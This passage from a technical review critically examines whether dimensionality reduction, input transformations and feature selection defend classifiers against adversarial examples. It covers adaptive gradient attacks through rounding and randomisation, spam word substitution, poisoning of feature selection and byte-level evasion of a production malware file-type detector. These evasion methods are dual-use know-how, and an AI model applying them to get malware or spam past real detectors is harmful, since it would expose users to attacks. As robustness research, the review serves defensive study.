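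Their general ℓ∞ bound has a similar limitation. It replaces ‖Wᵀu‖₁ with the length of u times the sum of W's column lengths, where each column holds one pixel's weights in all the components. Their definition of sparse PCA requires every row to have length 1, so with 100 components the squared weights add up to 100. If all 784 pixels share this total equally, the column lengths sum to 280, however many individual weights are zero. If half of the pixels have no weight in any component and the rest share the total equally, the sum falls to 198. The bound therefore improves when sparse PCA concentrates the weights on fewer pixels, much as feature selection does.

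The explanation fails under ℓ2. The bound for a general classifier is the classifier's own sensitivity multiplied by the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a change to its input. Ordinary PCA has orthogonal rows of length 1, so its spectral norm is 1. Sparse PCA also has rows of length 1, so its spectral norm can't be lower, and it is higher if any two rows aren't orthogonal. For example, two rows with an inner product of 0.5 give a spectral norm of √1.5, or about 1.22. Sparsity therefore either leaves this bound unchanged or makes it worse. A particular linear classifier may still have a smaller ‖Wᵀu‖₂ after sparse PCA, but nothing in the argument makes this likely.

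Any ℓ2 advantage in the experiments must then come from what the network learned after the projection, such as larger margins or smaller weights. Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory takes the margin as given. They also describe how to calculate exact radii for linear classifiers, which would test the explanation directly, but report no such results. Measuring ‖Wᵀu‖₁ and the margin for linear classifiers trained after each kind of PCA would show whether the norm or the margin accounts for the gain.

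### Larger images and modern networks

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a modern network on PCA-reduced large images and then attack the whole pipeline. Recent work on large images has looked at related questions instead. For instance, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied image resolution but did not use PCA.

Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, using residual networks and vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They applied PCA only to the test images, without retraining the networks, and let the attacker change each image after compression. PCA therefore couldn't remove the part of the attack that lay along the discarded directions. The experiment is relevant when an attacker can tamper with an image that somebody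 else has already compressed, but it doesn't measure how well PCA protects a network when the attacker changes the original.

Evans and colleagues conclude that compression makes attacks more effective, but their CIFAR-10 results for PCA show almost no effect. An 18-layer residual network had 94.98% accuracy on clean images. The fast gradient sign method, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, lowered this to 18.72% on ordinary images and 18.11% on PCA-compressed images, with nearly the same measured distortion. Projected gradient descent lowered accuracy to zero in both cases.

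Other details of the study make its broader claim uncertain. Evans and colleagues state that the budgets were identical, but their default settings for projected gradient descent are 2/255 with five steps on ordinary images and 0.02 with ten steps after PCA. The second budget is about 2.5 times the first. They also say they did not further train the networks pre-trained on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the two datasets have different classes.

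Their theoretical argument also has an error. They divide a network's margin by the fastest rate at which its output can change, and call the result an upper limit on the robust radius. It is actually a lower limit, because an attacker who can't change the output faster than this must move the input at least that far. A smaller value after compression would weaken the guarantee without showing that the actual radius had shrunk.

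The size of the covariance matrix is one obstacle to a proper test of PCA on large images. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the full matrix has about 22.7 billion entries and needs roughly 90 gigabytes in single precision. Approximate methods can find the top components without building it. The networks also take an image as input, so the experimenter would have to convert the components back into pixels, as Carlini and Wagner did on MNIST. To test whether their negative result holds beyond digits, the experimenter could retrain the same network on those reconstructions, attack the original pixels through the projection, and compare its robustness with that of a network trained without PCA.

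## Autoencoders, random projections and coarser inputs

PCA projects data onto a flat surface, which fits poorly if the data lie near a curved one. An autoencoder is a neural network that can follow the curve. Its encoder turns the input into a shorter list of numbers, called the code, and its decoder approximately reconstructs the input from the code. Training minimises the difference between the input and the reconstruction and, as with PCA, doesn't use labels.

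A practitioner can train a classifier on an autoencoder's code, or put the whole autoencoder in front of an existing classifier and pass on the reconstructed images. Bao (2018) tried both in a master's thesis, *Mitigating Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning Systems through Dimensionality Reduction and Denoising*, using logistic regression on a two-class version of MNIST. A white-box attack on the full pipeline searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that fooled it. Without an autoencoder, clean accuracy was 96.6% and the average change had an ℓ2 norm of 0.97.

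The table gives results for classifiers trained on the codes of single-layer encoders. The right-hand columns are for denoising autoencoders, which learn to rebuild clean images from images with random noise added.

| Numbers in the code | Ordinary: clean accuracy | Ordinary: ℓ2 change | Denoising: clean accuracy | Denoising: ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 96.7% | 0.95 | 98.2% | 1.87 |
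| 196 | 95.9% | 0.93 | 98.3% | 1.61 |
| 49 | 95.2% | 0.89 | 96.0% | 1.58 |
| 12 | 91.2% | 0.76 | 94.0% | 1.41 |

Ordinary single-layer encoders left the classifier about as easy to fool as before, or easier. Some two-layer encoders did worse, with changes as small as 0.64 enough to fool the classifier, but Bao recorded only the least robust of these models. When the autoencoder passed reconstructed images to the existing classifier, the average change needed to fool it rose to as much as 1.43. Compression can't explain this gain, because that autoencoder's code had 784 numbers.

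Denoising helped, but least with the narrowest codes. Training logistic regression directly on noisy images also raised the average change to 1.42, although clean accuracy fell to 94.6%. The extra robustness therefore seems to come from learning to ignore noise, and narrowing the code only reduces it.

### Random projections

A random projection multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers with fewer rows than columns. It needs no training data and roughly preserves the relative distances between inputs. For example, projecting 784 pixels onto 100 random orthogonal directions shrinks most distances to about 36% of their original length (√(100/784)).

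The distance between two class means shrinks in the same way, but a white-box attacker can still put the whole change into the 100 remaining directions. For a linear classifier with its boundary halfway between the class means, the largest possible ℓ2 radius at either mean therefore falls to about 36% of its previous value. PCA with 100 components reduces this radius much less if the classes differ mainly along high-variance directions.

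This fits Al-Najjar and Megyeri's finding that networks trained on random projections were less robust than those trained on principal components. Keeping the projection secret may not help much either. If an attacker computes a change without knowing the projection, the projection shrinks that change to about 36% of its original size, but it shrinks the distance between the classes by about as much.

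### Rounding pixels and compressing images

Reducing an image to b bits per pixel rounds every pixel to the nearest of 2ᵇ evenly spaced values, so one bit leaves only black and white. JPEG compression instead rewrites each block of 8×8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. In both cases, the hope is that rounding will erase a small adversarial change.

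Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, put such steps in front of networks already trained on full-precision images. Their attacker knew the network but not the rounding, so these were in effect transfer attacks. They ran nine to eleven attacks on each dataset, each on 100 images that the network had classified correctly. This is how often the network was right, averaged over the attacks:

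| Dataset | Rounding | Clean accuracy, before and after rounding | Accuracy under attack, before and after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit | 99.4%, 99.3% | 13.0%, 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 94.8%, 93.1% | 2.3%, 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4 bits | 69.7%, 68.0% | 2.8%, 52.1% |

The averages combine very different results for different attack norms. On MNIST, rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 100% against the ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but accuracy stayed at 0% against the ℓ0 version, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

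Xu and colleagues didn't recommend rounding alone as a defence. They noted that an attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, producing an image that looks plain grey but becomes any black-and-white picture the attacker wants after rounding. They proposed comparing the network's predictions for an image before and after squeezing, and rejecting the image if the predictions differ too much. With rounding and smoothing combined, this method detected 98% of successful attacks on MNIST and about 85% on the other two datasets, again with an attacker who didn't know about the defence.

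In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five transformations on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. Three were 3-bit rounding, JPEG compression and random cropping, and the other two were more elaborate. Total variation minimisation drops a random half of the pixels and fills the gaps with the smoothest image that fits the rest. Image quilting replaces each small patch with a similar one from a database of a million clean patches.

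They tested the transformations both at test time only and with networks retrained on transformed images. With total variation minimisation or quilting at test time only, the network classified 30–40% of attacked images correctly, compared with 76% on clean images. Retraining made every transformation a much better defence, and quilting then stopped 80–90% of attacks. But the attacker had computed those attacks on the original network. When the attacker used the retrained network, but still left out the transformation, rounding and JPEG compression were weak defences, and the others gave accuracy of up to about 50%.

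Guo and colleagues thought their two best methods were strong because they are random and an attacker can't easily compute gradients through them. The obvious test would therefore be an attack that gets a useful gradient another way.

### How rounding and randomness hide the gradient

Rounding a network's inputs stalls a gradient attack because the output stays constant between rounding thresholds, so the gradient there is zero. But across many thresholds, the output still changes as much as it did without rounding.

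Suppose the pixels of a photograph are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the pipeline rounds them to 3 bits, which gives eight permitted values 1/7 apart. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.031, can push about 22% of the pixels over a rounding threshold in the direction they choose. Each of those pixels then jumps by 1/7, or 0.143, so the average shift is 0.22 × 0.143 = 0.031, the same as without rounding. On average, rounding therefore hardly moves the decision boundary of a linear classifier with many small weights. An ℓ2 attacker can even gain from rounding by changing only the pixels closest to a threshold, since a pixel 0.01 below a threshold needs a change of only 0.01 to jump by 0.143.

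The calculation is different for handwritten digits because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. With 1-bit rounding, an ℓ∞ change of 0.3 can't flip any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Rounding does move the boundary here, but an attacker who may change each pixel by slightly more than 0.5 can produce any black-and-white image after rounding.

Random preprocessing also makes the gradient less useful to an attacker. If the pipeline crops or resamples each image at random, a change computed from the gradient for one random draw may fail on the next. The attacker can average gradients over many draws to get around this. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a common part of length 1 and an unrelated random part of length 5. Averaging 100 draws shrinks the random part to about 5/√100 = 0.5, which leaves the common part about twice as long as the random part.

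Masking can also be accidental. Bao used sigmoid units, whose output flattens out for large positive or negative inputs. At an input of 10, the slope is about 0.00005, and the gradient calculation multiplies the slopes across layers. The attack's gradient was zero or nearly zero at the original images, and starting a small random step away rarely helped. Bao had to start the search from completely random images, so the attack may have missed smaller changes that would also have worked.

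PCA has no flat steps or randomness. Backpropagation through PCA multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix, which preserves the gradient's length because the components are orthogonal and have length 1. PCA therefore cannot flatten the gradient or make it unreliable, although the network behind it may still mask gradients.

### Attacks that account for the transformation

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked through such steps by treating them as if they changed nothing when computing the gradient:

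1. Pass the image through the real transformation and the network.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the transformed image.
3. Use that gradient to change the original image.
4. Repeat, averaging over several draws if the transformation is random.

This works because the output of the transformation is close to its input. For rounding, the substitute slope of 1 is the average slope of the staircase. The attack kept the real transformation in the first step because using a smooth approximation there too made the attack much weaker or useless in the tests.

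They tested the attack on InceptionV3, another ImageNet classifier, with Guo and colleagues' transformations applied to its inputs, and don't mention retraining it on transformed images. The best transformations had kept accuracy above 60% under the earlier attacks, with perturbations whose ℓ2 norm was 1% of the image's. With perturbations of the same size, the new attack reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong class every time. They add that quilting may be a stronger defence if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works.

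Training on coarse data doesn't make networks robust to adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros that shows which levels the pixel exceeds, so 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. CIFAR-10 networks trained on these codes had 50% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 in the original evaluation, but an attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%. For networks that also had adversarial training, accuracy fell from the published 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at 47%, so the encoding seems to have reduced robustness, probably because the network that used it had trained against a weaker attack.

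They also tested two methods that, like an autoencoder, move an image onto a learned surface before classifying it. PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. Their attack on Defense-GAN succeeded on only 45% of MNIST images. However, they found adversarial examples on the learned surface, which even a perfect projection would leave unchanged.

Rounding still helped in another adaptive test. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked Xu and colleagues' preprocessing steps on 100 randomly chosen, correctly classified test images per dataset. With 1-bit rounding on MNIST, they fooled the classifier on every image, but the average ℓ2 change rose from 1.38 without rounding to 3.86, enough to move roughly 60 pure black or white pixels to the rounding threshold. With 3-bit rounding, the average was only 1.43, so almost all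 of the benefit was gone.

On CIFAR-10, 3-bit rounding raised the average change from 0.214 to 0.945. This gain is less convincing because the calculation above suggests that rounding should do little for photographs. He and colleagues attacked from several random starting points, without computing a gradient through the rounding, and kept any image that still fooled the network after rounding. This search may miss much smaller changes that would also fool it. Smoothing gave no comparable benefit. A filter that replaces each pixel with the median of a 5×5 neighbourhood lowered the average change on MNIST to 0.612, perhaps because it damages the thin strokes of a digit.

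Xu and colleagues replied that many of these adaptive examples look suspicious to a person. The untargeted attack succeeded against their combined detector on 68% of MNIST images when the size of the change was unlimited, but on only 1% after they clipped the finished changes to 0.3 per pixel. This is not a fair test of the 0.3 limit, because an attacker working under that limit would have searched for a different change.

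No re-evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have retrained current networks on rounded, JPEG-compressed or autoencoded images and then attacked the whole pipeline adaptively. In the study by Evans and colleagues, the attacker changed the images after compression, so the attack didn't cover the whole pipeline. The clearest surviving gain from a coarser input is still on black-and-white digits.

### Signs of gradient masking

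Readers can often spot masking from a paper's own results. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack with the same budget should do at least as well, unless it gets stuck.
- **An attack without the model's gradients beats a white-box attack.** A white-box attacker could always use the transfer attack instead.
- **An unlimited budget doesn't give 100% success.** With no limit, the attacker could simply submit an image of another class.
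- **Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails.** The adversarial examples exist, and the gradient attack is missing them.
- **A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.** Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still available.

Guo and colleagues' results show a sign of gradient masking, because a one-step attack did more damage than an iterative one. For a network retrained with total variation minimisation, the fast gradient sign attack left 31% of images correctly classified, while its iterative version left 41% at the same average perturbation size. The thermometer networks showed a similar sign, with 80% accuracy under the original white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack.

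These comparisons are valid only when the attacks have equal perturbation budgets. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with 4-bit rounding, the one-step attack also did better than an iterative one, reducing accuracy to 21% rather than 29%. But the one-step attack's largest change per pixel was twice as big, which could explain the difference without any masking.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that high accuracy under white-box attacks, together with only fair accuracy under black-box ones, points to some masking and some real improvement. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers have come to treat the list of five signs as a sufficient test, although it doesn't catch every case. They focus on defences that inject random noise into the network, which can pass all five checks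 and still owe most of their apparent robustness to masking.

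## Feature selection in spam and malware detection

Spam filters and malware detectors often use thousands of yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a certain word or an app asks to use the camera. For such features, the natural limit on an attacker is the number of features they can change (the ℓ0 norm of the change), which here equals the ℓ1 norm. Several studies that set this kind of limit found that feature selection makes evasion easier.

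### Swapping a kept word for a dropped one

One reason is feature cross-substitution, in which the attacker replaces a feature that the filter uses with an equivalent one that feature selection removed. Li and Vorobeychik described it in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014).

Suppose a spam filter can use four words: "money", "cash", "prize" and "award". Each word adds 1 to an email's score, and the filter blocks any email that scores 1 or more. In the training data, spammers mostly wrote "money" and "prize", so feature selection keeps those two words and drops the others. A spammer now has three options:

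| Words in the email | Score with all four words | Score with the two selected words |
|---|---|---|
| "money" and "prize" | 2, blocked | 2, blocked |
| "cash" and "award" | 2, blocked | 0, delivered |
| None of the four | 0, delivered | 0, delivered |

If we only count changed words, the two filters look equally robust, because the smallest change that gets an email past either of them is deleting two words. But without those words, the email no longer makes the spammer's offer. Swapping the words keeps the offer but only gets past the filter with selected features.

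Earlier research measured the spammer's penalty for altering an email as Σ aᵢ|x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, where x is the spammer's preferred email, x′ is the altered version, and aᵢ is how much feature i matters to the spammer. Li and Vorobeychik group the features into classes of equivalents and assign no penalty to a swap within a class. Under their measure, the penalty is 2 for evading the four-word filter and 0 for evading the two-word filter. When only the size of the change matters, an attacker gains nothing by changing features that the model ignores. But a spammer also has to preserve the message, and can do so by replacing words the filter uses with equivalents it ignores.

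They tested the effect on emails from Enron, an energy company, with 3,172 training and 2,000 test messages in each of five rounds. They ranked words by the difference between their frequencies in spam and in legitimate mail, and kept between 5 and 1,000 of them. They trained naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier), a linear SVM, an SVM with a curved boundary, and a neural network. The attacker queried the filter a limited number of times to look for an alteration with a low penalty, and sent the original email if every alteration's penalty was too high.

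The number of words that minimized the error tended to be larger with an attacker than without one, whichever cost measure the attacker used. Swaps between words that differed by up to two letters could raise the error further, especially when the classes of equivalents were large. Li and Vorobeychik give the error rates only as curves, so the size of the effect is hard to state. Their attacker had few queries and no access to the model, so a white-box attacker might raise the error more.

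They also proposed merging equivalent words instead of dropping them. In the example, the filter would use the two features "money or cash" and "prize or award". It would have as few features as the filter with selection, but spammers could not evade it by swapping equivalent words. On the Enron emails, this method often beat two existing methods designed for adversarial settings, but it did relatively poorly on another email collection. It also requires the defender to know the equivalents in advance.

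They also proposed training a linear classifier against simulated attackers with an L1 penalty, as in the Lasso. When the simulated attackers were allowed more queries, training produced classifiers that used more features.

### Selection that takes the attacker into account

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, a paper that first appeared in 2016, changed the selection rule itself. An ordinary wrapper method picks the features that give the highest accuracy, G. Their method maximises G + λS, where S is the average size of the smallest change that evades detection and λ sets the weight given to security. The version that starts with no features works as follows:

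1. Add each unused feature in turn to the current set, train a classifier and estimate its accuracy.
2. Attack that classifier and record the average smallest change that gets a malicious example past it.
3. Keep the feature with the best combined score.
4. Repeat until the set has the required size.

Another version starts with all the features and removes them one at a time. Zhang and colleagues compared each version with the ordinary method at the same number of features. They set every detector to misclassify 1% of legitimate examples and measured the share of malicious ones it caught.

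| | Spam emails | Malicious PDF files |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Linear SVM | SVM with a curved boundary |
| Features before selection | 500 words | Counts of 114 keywords |
| Features after selection | 100 to 400 | 23 to 91 |
| Training and test examples per run | 2,500 and 2,500 | 500 and 500 |
| Attack | Add or remove up to 20 words | Add up to 50 keywords |
| Result without an attack | No significant difference | No significant loss |
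| Result under white-box attack | New method significantly better | Better on average, but rarely significantly |
| Result under transfer attack | New method significantly better | Significantly better with 23, 46 or 68 features if the attacker could add more than 3 keywords |

Despite the gain on spam, an attacker who had only a substitute model but knew which words the filter used could still evade it almost every time by changing up to 20 words. The comparison also does not show whether either selection method is better than no selection, because both detectors in each pair had the same number of features. Zhang and colleagues rely mainly on earlier studies for the claim that selection weakens detectors.

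Their PDF experiment suggests a simpler rule, which is to prefer signs of malware that an attacker can't easily remove. A malware author can easily add objects to a PDF but may corrupt the file by removing them, so the new method mostly chose keywords that are more common in malicious files. If a linear detector gives every feature a positive or zero weight towards "malicious", adding features can never lower a file's score, so an attacker who can only add features can't make a detected file evade detection.

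Similarly, Bao and colleagues suggest removing only features that indicate harmless behaviour. This would probably cause more false alarms, because the detector loses its evidence that a file is safe. It also fails if the attacker can hide malicious features, for instance by encrypting part of the file.

Simulating attacks during selection takes a lot of computation. Choosing 100 of 500 words one at a time means evaluating 45,050 candidate sets. With five-fold cross-validation, that requires training and attacking 225,250 classifiers. Zhang and colleagues write that their method extends to neural networks, but they tested only SVMs, which take much less computation to train.

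They also tested whether a measure of how evenly a linear classifier's weights are spread over the features could replace the simulated attacks, since it takes less computation. Earlier researchers had expected classifiers with more even weights to be harder to evade. Across 200 linear classifiers, evenness had almost no correlation with the number of changes an attacker needed. One reason is that evenness doesn't account for the margin. The classifiers with 25 and 9 equally weighted features in the earlier example are both perfectly even, but the one with 9 takes fewer changes to evade.

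### Feature reduction in malware networks

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) tested feature selection on neural networks. They used DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. It has 545,333 yes-or-no features, and an average app has 48 of them. Some features describe an app's code, and others describe its manifest, which lists the app's components and the permissions it requests.

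Grosse and colleagues' white-box attack could add up to 20 manifest features to a malicious app but could not remove any. Each addition takes one extra line in the manifest and doesn't affect how the app works. The attack repeatedly used the gradient to choose the feature that would do most to make the app look harmless. They measured success as the share of malicious apps that the network detected before the attack but missed afterwards, and they report a baseline of about 62% for networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons and no feature selection.

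| Features kept | Number kept | Attack success | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest features only | 233,727 | Up to 99% | Less robust |
| All except the largest one or two of the eight feature groups | 234,845 or 49,116 | Mostly above the baseline | Mostly less robust |
| Features that are not extremely rare | 44,942 to 177,438 | Mostly above the baseline, but about 8% lower in one case | Mostly less robust |
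| Highest mutual information with the label | 250 to 1,600 | Mostly 70% or more | Less robust |
| Highest mutual information with the label | About 1,700 | About 60% | Little change |
| Lowest mutual information with the label | Varied | 82% on average | Less robust |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that feature reduction usually weakens the network, because each remaining feature has more influence on the result. Some of their tests support this better than others.

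Keeping only manifest features leaves exactly the features the attacker could change. The 99% success rate therefore shows the danger of discarding features the attacker can't change, and it might have been much lower if the same number of features had come from both inside and outside the manifest. Dropping the largest group, the 310,447 network addresses found in the code, has a similar problem because this attacker wasn't allowed to add them.

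The smaller differences may be due to chance. Attack success ranged from 35% to 84% across the networks Grosse and colleagues trained without feature selection. Even among those with two layers of 200 neurons, it ranged from 63% to 78%, depending on the share of malware in the training batches. A drop of 8% in one network is therefore weak evidence that removing rare features helps.

The baseline for the mutual information tests is also uncertain. Those networks trained on batches that were half malware. In the paper's results, attacks on an unreduced network of the same shape, trained the same way, succeeded 69% of the time rather than 62%. Compared with that 69% baseline, choosing the most informative features made little difference in many cases, and the network with about 1,700 features was more robust than the unreduced one. The result for the least informative features is clearer, since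 82% is well above either baseline.

Grosse and colleagues left open whether a more careful selection method could help, and researchers were still comparing standard methods on security data in 2026.

### The case for the Lasso

Bao and colleagues reject the claim that feature selection weakens a classifier. They used the Lasso to select features while training logistic regression models, and attacked the models with full knowledge of them. In the digit experiment described earlier, only the ℓ1 distance fell steadily as they removed pixels. The ℓ2 distance hardly changed except in the smallest model, where it fell, and the ℓ∞ distance rose about tenfold.

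They also studied two kinds of malware, again dividing each distance by the largest one possible for that number of features. One dataset records how often 1,770 programs, including 828 examples of ransomware, call each of 232 system functions. The other contains keyword counts for about 12,000 PDFs. Their security score is the average of the three divided distances:

| Dataset | Features, before and after | Change in security score | Loss of accuracy |
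|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 232, 10 | About 3.5 times as high | About 6% |
| PDF malware | 114, 10 | About 1.7 times as high | 0.3% |

The score can rise even when evasion takes the attacker much less work. Bao and colleagues calculate the ℓ1 part of the score by dividing the total change by the number of features. If that part rose by the same factor as the overall score, the total change needed to evade the ransomware detector fell to 3.5 × 10/232, or 15%, of its original size. The same calculation for PDFs also gives 15%. They published the total change only for the digits, so the true figures for ransomware and PDFs could be higher or lower.

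To support their claim that attacks on small models are easier to detect, they measured the statistical difference between attacked and ordinary inputs, which grew as the number of features fell. But the difference between two sets of ordinary inputs grew at about the same rate. A detector has to distinguish attacks from natural variation, and the attacks stood out from that variation no more than they did with more features. The measurements are therefore weak support for dividing the distances, even when the defender runs a detector.

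### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main results. Only two studies, one by Li and Vorobeychik and the other by Grosse and colleagues, tested neural networks on security data with fewer features. Both found that feature selection usually made evasion easier. The conclusion that it makes evasion harder comes entirely from work on logistic regression.

| Study | Model | Selection | What the attacker pays for | Effect of using fewer features |
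|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Vorobeychik | Naive Bayes, two SVMs, neural network | Difference in word frequency | Changed words, with or without free swaps | Usually easier to evade |
| Grosse and colleagues | Neural networks | Feature groups, rarity, mutual information | Added features, up to 20 | Usually easier to evade |
| Bao and colleagues, undivided distances on digits | Logistic regression | Lasso | ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ change | Easier in ℓ1, similar in ℓ2, harder in ℓ∞ |
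| Bao and colleagues, divided distances | Logistic regression | Lasso | Change relative to the number of features | Harder to evade |

Bao and colleagues partly blame the selection methods in earlier studies, since filter and wrapper methods often produce worse models than the Lasso. This can't be the main explanation, because their own Lasso models also became easier to fool, as measured by the total change. None of these studies compares a filter, a wrapper and the Lasso at the same number of features under the same attack, so the effect of the method alone is unknown.

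The choice of norm explains much more of the difference in results. Feature selection reduced robustness under ℓ0 and ℓ1, the relevant norms when each change to an email or an app makes the attack harder. It improved robustness under ℓ∞, which could matter for sensor readings or pixels, where an attacker can make many small changes at once.

The attacks also differ in which changes they allow. Bao and colleagues describe an algorithm that can raise or lower any feature by a fraction, so it may remove half a keyword from a PDF. Zhang and colleagues allow the attacker only to add whole keywords. Feature selection has very different effects in the two cases, because an attacker who can only add features gains most when the detector relies on signs of harmless behaviour.

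Bao and colleagues reduced the number of features by strengthening the Lasso penalty, so their baseline, the model with the most features, also had the weakest penalty. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger penalty, which discourages weights that fit chance patterns in limited data, and not from the smaller number of features. They could have separated the two effects by comparing the small models with one that keeps every feature but has a strong ℓ2 penalty.

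Bao and colleagues also respond to cross-substitution by distinguishing features that the designer never included, such as the misspelling "prof1t", from features that selection removed. A misspelling that was never in the vocabulary can evade a filter whether or not the filter uses selection, so selection should not be blamed for it. They further argue that removed features are irrelevant or redundant, so they should be of little use to an attacker. But a redundant feature may still help an attacker. If "cash" and "money" often appear in the same spam, the Lasso will tend to keep one and drop the other, and the attacker can then use the dropped word in place of the one the filter kept.

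### Selecting features inside the network

Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues (2021), in *Less is More*, moved feature selection from the input to the network's last hidden layer. They start from the observation that attacks often activate neurons there that the original image would not. For each image, the network does the following:

1. Make small adjustments to the image that reduce the total activation in the last hidden layer.
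2. Compare the activations before and after the adjustment.
3. Set the activations that changed most to zero, and classify the image from the rest.

They combined this with adversarial training and tested it on small photographs, not security data. Under a 20-step projected gradient descent attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.4%, compared with 47.3% for adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.2%. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, robust accuracy rose from 23.9% to 28.6%.

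These gains are hard to interpret. Unlike the comparison networks, the networks with feature selection were also trained on softened labels, which train a network to be slightly less certain of the correct class. Ozfatura and colleagues report that the amount of softening significantly affects both kinds of accuracy. Choosing which activations to drop is also an abrupt step that can produce misleading gradients for a gradient attack, as rounding does. The paper's main text describes no adaptive attack designed to get around the search and the selection together.

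The network also needs to learn to classify from the selected features, so adding selection to a finished model may do harm. Applying selection to an adversarially trained network that had never used it lowered robust accuracy from 47.3% to 39.3%, even though the activations were chosen by comparing the attacked image with the original, which a real defender wouldn't have.

### Poisoning the selection step

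An attacker who can influence the training data may be able to decide which features the model keeps. Suppose a filter keeps every word whose frequencies in spam and legitimate mail differ by at least 45 percentage points. One word appears in 600 of 1,000 spam emails and in 10% of legitimate ones, so the difference is 50 points. The attacker sends another 200 obvious spam emails that don't contain the word. Its frequency in spam falls to 600 out of 1,200, the difference falls to 40 points, and the filter drops the word, so the attacker can then use it without affecting the filter's decisions.

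Xiao and colleagues studied poisoning attacks on feature selection. A method that resists altered test inputs doesn't necessarily resist these attacks. PCA is also vulnerable, since poisoned data can change the components. Zhang and colleagues cite researchers who protected a network-traffic monitor with a version of PCA that is less sensitive to outliers.

### Keeping the selected features secret

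Most of the malware experiments above change a list of numerical features. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) distinguish this from attacks that change the malicious file itself and must keep it working. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) changed real files to attack Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Gmail uses it to send attachments to suitable malware scanners. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF, the file may go to a scanner that can't recognise the threat.

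Magika reads only the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file, 1,536 in all, which is an extreme form of feature selection. The white-box attack fooled it on 90% of files across seven common formats, including PDFs and Word documents, by changing at most 13 bytes that the file didn't need to work. Thirteen bytes are a negligible part of a file of several megabytes, but they are 0.8% of what Magika reads. Nasr and colleagues note that this percentage is typical of attacks on other models. They add that a malware author has little reason to keep the number of changes small, since no person compares the altered file with the original.

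The attack was easy to run because Google had published the same model that Gmail used. Nasr and colleagues therefore looked for ways to make the production model differ from the public one. Retraining it from a different random start cut the success rate to 35% for a transfer attack that changed 10 bytes, compared with 90% for a white-box attack. But an attacker who trained several substitute models and looked for changes that fooled all of them could get close to the white-box rate.

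They also tried having the production model read different bytes from the public one. This lowered the success of transfer attacks, since changing a byte that the model doesn't read has no effect. They also tested it against an attacker who knew the general scheme but not the secret choices. The protection depends on keeping the byte positions secret and does not make the network itself more robust, so an attacker who learned them could go back to the white-box attack.

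Nasr and colleagues judged that standard measures such as randomisation did not reduce attack success enough, so they developed a further defence, which Gmail now uses. Against the defended model, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

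## Recent tests of standard feature reduction on security data

Two studies from 2026 applied standard feature reduction to security data and then attacked the resulting classifiers. Both found that reduction often made the attacks less effective, whereas Grosse and colleagues had mostly found the opposite for Android malware. The kind of attack may explain the difference. The Android attacker could switch on up to 20 features, while the attackers in the 2026 studies changed every feature a little.

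### Intrusion detection with fewer features

An intrusion detection system looks for attacks in network traffic, often by classifying flows. A flow is all the packets exchanged in one connection, and it is described by features such as duration, packet length and the time between packets. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a draft released for feedback, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) trained neural networks to tell malicious flows from harmless ones, using CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of simulated company traffic.

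They ranked 123 features with an F-test, which divides a feature's variance between the classes by its variance within them, and kept the top 12, 30, 50, 75 or 100, or all 123. The networks had one to five hidden layers and used ReLU, tanh or ELU activations, with or without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

Three white-box attacks changed the features directly: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, and the basic iterative method, which resembles projected gradient descent but starts from the original input. The ℓ∞ budgets went up to 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation of a numerical feature.

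elShehaby and Matrawy count about 2,200 configurations. Their design choices allow only 180 different networks, so the total probably counts each network again for every attack and budget. Their confidence intervals cover variation across these settings, not variation between repeated trainings of the same network.

Attack success, the share of adversarial examples that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, generally rose with the number of features and layers. Attacks succeeded least often against ReLU networks, and dropout made little difference.

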